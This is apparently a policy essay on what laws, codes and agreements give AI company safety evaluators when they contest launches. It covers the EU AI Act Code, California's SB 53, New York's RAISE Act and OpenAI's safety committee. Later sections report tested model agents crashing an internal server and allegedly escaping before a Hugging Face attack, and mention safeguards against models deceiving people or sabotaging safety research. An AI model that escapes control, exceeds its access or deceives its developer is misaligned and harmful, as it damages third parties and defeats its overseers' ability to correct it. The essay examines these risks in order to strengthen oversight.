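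After employers began diversity training, the odds that a manager was a white woman fell by about 9% at those without a federal contract and rose by about 11% at contractors. Kalev and colleagues thought the difference was probably because contractors usually made someone responsible for compliance. Training also worked better for white women at employers that had a plan, a committee or full-time staff.

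Full-time staff, however, raised the odds for black managers more at employers without a contract, by 23% for black women and 27% for black men, compared with 8% and 10% among contractors. This fits the suspicion about bank risk officers that a company gives more power to an officer it wanted than to one it had to appoint. It is only weak evidence, because the federal rules required a responsible person but not necessarily a full-time one, and the results for white women did not follow the same pattern.

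An AI company could apply the main finding by making one named person responsible for each catastrophic risk, with enough time and staff to work on it. That person's success would be harder to measure than a diversity officer's, because attacks that did not happen cannot be counted each year as managers from underrepresented groups can. Safety staff may also have to stop their company from selling a product, which a diversity committee seldom has to do.

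### What an empty procedure leaves behind

Defenders of mandates can reply that even a procedure that starts out as box-ticking creates a record, a staff position and a precedent. Safety staff may be able to use these later, perhaps after an accident or a change of leadership.

The record is useful if it contains something true, like the approvals that Helen Toner checked at OpenAI. But a cursory assessment can work against staff. If last year's report found "no significant risks" after a few hours' work, a product manager can cite it this year as proof that the evaluator is exaggerating. A report that lists the tests staff did not have time to run would be harder to misuse.

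The evidence for creating a compliance post is better. According to Kalev and colleagues, Edelman and Petterson found in 1999 that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but they expanded programmes to recruit women and minorities, which did increase it. Kalev and colleagues' own data on recruitment are consistent with this, since targeted recruitment was followed by a 10% to 14% rise in the odds for each of the three groups. A compliance officer hired to file reports at an AI company might likewise use her position to commission better tests. She would need a budget and some freedom, which an executive who wanted only the reports might not give her.

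Required plans can have an effect even when their goals are unrealistic. Kalev and colleagues describe Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, whose affirmative action plans set goals for hiring women and black men. The goals were wildly optimistic and virtually no employer met them, but Leonard found that they still had positive effects on hiring. A safety framework that a company never fully meets could similarly help staff, provided executives still feel some obligation to explain the shortfall.

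Precedents are the least certain of the three benefits. Product teams came to expect responsible-AI reviews once companies made them compulsory, but a hurried review also sets a precedent. If a company launches a model after one week of tests and nothing goes wrong, the product manager will ask why the next model needs three weeks. Evaluators could answer more easily if the company had recorded how much time they requested for the first model and which tests they had to leave out.

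## What AI laws now give safety staff

An evaluator may be able to cite a law even if their company has set no helpful precedent. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (usually called SB 53) set safety rules for the largest AI developers. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027. All three laws require companies to do some things that safety staff would otherwise have to request as a favour, but none requires a named employee to approve a launch or gives safety staff a right to refuse one.

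### Working conditions under the European code

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most powerful models, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies, and Meta's evaluators cannot hold the company to the Code's wording.

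Before putting a new model on the European market, a company that has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It may release the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. An evaluator can therefore hold executives to criteria they set before this launch was at stake, as long as those criteria are clear enough that a model could fail them.

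The Code is more specific about evaluators' working conditions and recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with enough computing power, engineers and access to the model. GPT-4o's evaluators had one week. A manager can still shorten the recommended period, but the company may have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A product team in a hurry to release a model has a reason to claim this exception, and the company's own evaluators will usually have the test results that support or contradict the claim.

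Each company must decide who oversees, manages and monitors its work on systemic risks and who checks that the work is adequate, but no named person has to sign the report. The Code presumes that a company has assigned these roles properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors the work does not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, where safety staff are now part of the research organisation, an employee could cite this presumption to argue for a more independent reporting line, though OpenAI could reply that the Code allows other arrangements.

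Companies that sign also promise to let staff challenge decisions about risk, and not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. Kodama and Chen quote a broad definition of retaliation that includes dismissal, negative evaluations and a hostile work environment. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing directive has also given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts come under EU law, but most evaluators in San Francisco do not have such contracts.

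The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it. The Commission has had these powers only since August, so a compliance officer can quote the maximum fine to her colleagues but not a typical one.

### California makes companies follow their own rules

Under SB 53, frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to launch a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The company chooses the reviewers and decides what happens if they find a problem.

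In California, a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. This penalty is too small to matter much by itself, since the executive in the earlier example would skip the review even if she were certain to pay the fine. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the largest possible EU fine equals the maximum California penalty for 900 violations.

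The rules on what the company publishes may be more useful to safety staff. By the day it launches a new or substantially modified model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about its compliance with the framework. If a manager wants to leave a serious finding out of the report, an evaluator can object that the omission might be illegal.

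The ban does not cover a company's good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The company will find it harder to claim this exception if executives read the evaluator's memo describing the problem before publication. Her memo then works much like an internal auditor's under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, except that the penalty falls on the company instead of an executive.

Executives can also change the framework. The law requires them to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can apparently loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and publish the justification a month later. This is still harder than revising a private policy, because the public and the attorney general can read the justification.

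### Separate documents for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a legal framework alongside their voluntary one. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. An employee who wants to cite a promise has reason to care which document it appears in, because SB 53 penalises a company for failing to comply with its legal framework, while breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy is not automatically a violation.

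At OpenAI, some of the promises that would help safety staff most appear in the voluntary Preparedness Framework but not in the company's legal framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, compared the two. Only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while the legal framework says that the company "may" seek outside input.

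The legal framework is even less helpful to an employee who wants to know who is responsible for a launch. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The framework names no individual, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail about who decides on launches.

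It does contain one firm commitment, which is that OpenAI will not deploy a model while the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. When OpenAI justifies accepting a risk, it must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. If an evaluator later finds that one of those conditions has occurred, they have a good argument for reopening the decision.

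There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, because a company that could be fined for missing any target it published would publish only easy ones. A separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher, but executives can abandon those higher targets with less legal risk, which is a disadvantage for employees who rely on them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, before OpenAI had published its separate legal framework, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project said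 OpenAI did not seem to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it released with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. However, OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

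Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow it. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. I find that the most convincing part of the complaint, because a company that can wait until launch day to decide what its rule means has nearly as much freedom as one with no rule.

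The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In September, Not For Private Gain, whose authors include Calvin, still described the violation as something that "some have claimed" and mentioned no ruling or penalty. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's safety staff objected to the launch, so the dispute is not an example of executives overruling them. It does suggest that staff should ask for a written interpretation of any unclear rule well before a model is ready, because once the launch date is close, everyone will know which interpretation allows the launch.

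### Protection for employees who report a danger

SB 53 protects individual employees better than it protects their findings. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes most people who test models for dangerous abilities. The law bars their company from retaliating against them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their boss about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

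Few evaluators could show that a particular launch posed a danger on that scale. But the law also protects evaluators who reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own framework or publishing a misleading report. That is much easier to support, because an evaluator can compare a document with what the company did. A report to her own boss counts, so she might gain some protection just by objecting in writing and naming the rule she thinks the company is about to break.

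A safety employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Boeing's unit members, by contrast, have sometimes waited more than a year for the FAA to finish investigating an allegation of pressure.

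The law protects people who disclose information. It does not mention an employee who simply refuses to approve a launch, so a manager could move her to another team and say she was slow or uncooperative. She would then have to connect the move to something she had reported.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must give whoever makes a report monthly updates on the investigation's findings and actions. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses. This gives evaluators a route around their managers, but it may be too slow to affect a launch. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra less than four weeks before the launch, so an anonymous report made that day could lawfully have reached the directors after the launch.

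### New York's law from January 2027

The RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires a published framework and a transparency report, and a company that breaks its own framework violates the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Lawmakers originally set these at $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

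New York will require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Companies must also file a statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the statement every two years. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the statement to name three people whom officials can contact. The main contact is responsible for receiving officials' questions but does not have to certify that any model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for companies of this size.

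New York's law has no whistleblower clause of its own. Its main advantage is that the new office can make rules, including further requirements to report or publish information. If California's reports prove too thin, New York could ask for more detail without a new law. An evaluator might then be able to cite a rule about what an assessment must contain, which neither state's law now gives her.

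### Models that companies use internally

An employee worried about an unreleased model has less to cite. Both states define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model it keeps for itself. The company must still explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and send officials a confidential summary of its assessments, normally every three months.

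Kwon and Casper found several weaknesses in these rules. Companies have to review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Officials receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and can't independently check the summaries. A model can also change a great deal between summaries. In Kwon and Casper's hypothetical example, a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it may have nothing new to disclose until the next summary.

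European rules go further because they require companies to manage risk throughout a model's life. Kwon and Casper argue that these rules probably cover most models in internal use. But companies must send the detailed report to the AI Office only when they put a model on the market, so European officials may know a company's general procedures without knowing what its strongest internal model can do.

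The attack on Hugging Face shows how this affects staff. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a test of its models on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the models' agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the weakness they had used and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed that month. An employee who opposed resuming the tests could have called them reckless but would have struggled to name a section of SB 53 that prohibited them.

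Even the attack did not trigger California's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. In August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. With the legislative session almost over, it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act.

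California's attorney general instead used laws that long predate AI. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that he sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

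The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI can contest this in court, but safety staff can already use the lawsuit to argue to executives that an attorney general may one day read the staff's warnings and ask what the company did about them. FTC enforcement of a similarly vague standard helped American privacy officers. If the court orders OpenAI to change how it tests models, staff there will also be able to cite a specific duty that covers work before a launch.

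### The agreements behind OpenAI's safety committee

Two agreements that cover only OpenAI come closest to creating a legally backed veto over AI releases. OpenAI needed the cooperation of the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), said it had won concessions to ensure that OpenAI would put safety first. The agreements confirm that the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent's board can require safeguards and halt a release. The company's directors must also ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters.

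That second rule could be very useful in an argument, because directors deciding a safety question are supposed to ignore any sales lost to a delay. However, the rule binds only directors, who don't hear about most launch decisions until executives and product managers have made them. OpenAI also hasn't published how it decides what counts as a safety and security matter.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to discuss the matter with a reporter in 2025, but he testified about it at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said that the committee's requests for more information had also delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted.

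This is some of the best evidence in AI that a required approval can change a launch, since Kolter was under oath and OpenAI's executives could have contradicted him. It leaves out which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and whether safety staff had asked for them. It also doesn't show that the agreements led to the delays, because the committee could already delay releases before OpenAI signed them. The agreements do make that power harder to remove, since OpenAI would have to answer to two attorneys general.

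In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 commitments in the agreements. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI had met another eight, mostly because there was no public sign of a breach. It called OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

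The most important finding for safety staff is that there was no public evidence that the committee's members, who are part-time directors, had any dedicated staff to help oversee the company. This leaves them dependent on executives' briefings. The group also noted that almost every member of the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who, like Kolter, would serve only the nonprofit, and it had not done so by September.

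The group's members have campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so they were likely to look hard for failures. But they rated eight commitments as only presumed met, which shows how little outsiders can check. An employee may know whether OpenAI is keeping those commitments, and the attorneys general could ask its leaders about them at their regular meetings.

### Federal access and the bills in Congress

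No federal law gives safety staff a similar argument. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

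If a company gives the government a finished model 30 days before launch, its own evaluators could use those days for more tests. But a company can decline to take part, and the government had not explained how it would treat a bad result. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies had begun to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out.

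Three bills proposed in Congress would set stronger rules, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills would differ considerably in their effects on safety staff.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. A product manager would then need a convincing assessment to launch, so she would have a reason to want thorough work from her company's evaluators. She would also have a reason to discourage them from writing down doubts that the regulator might read.

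The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability would make companies account for harm to people who are not their customers. The evaluators could also learn of problems before a launch. But the bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

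Representative Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still stop a dangerous model, but an evaluator arguing with her colleagues would have no federal test or threshold to cite.

The table compares the existing rules with the protections that help signers in aviation and medicine. It leaves out the bills. New York's rules do not apply until January.

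| Protection | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Agreements with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person must sign | No | No | No, only contacts for officials | No |
| Someone can refuse a launch | Commission can restrict a model | Nobody named | Nobody named | Safety and Security Committee |
| Defined standard | Criteria the company sets | Framework the company writes | Framework the company writes | Directors must consider only the mission |
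| Reporting line outside the business | Encouraged for the executive who monitors risk | Anonymous reports reach directors each quarter | None | Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Protection from dismissal | Promise not to retaliate, enforceable for contracts under EU law | Ban on retaliation for reporting | None in the Act | None for staff |
| Personal liability | Fines fall on the company | Penalties fall on the company | Penalties fall on the company | None specific to staff |
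| Time and staff | Adequate resources, with 20 business days recommended | Company decides | Company decides | Company must support the nonprofit |
| Outside reader | AI Office and outside evaluators | Public and state officials | Public and a new state office | Attorneys general |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | No fixed amount |
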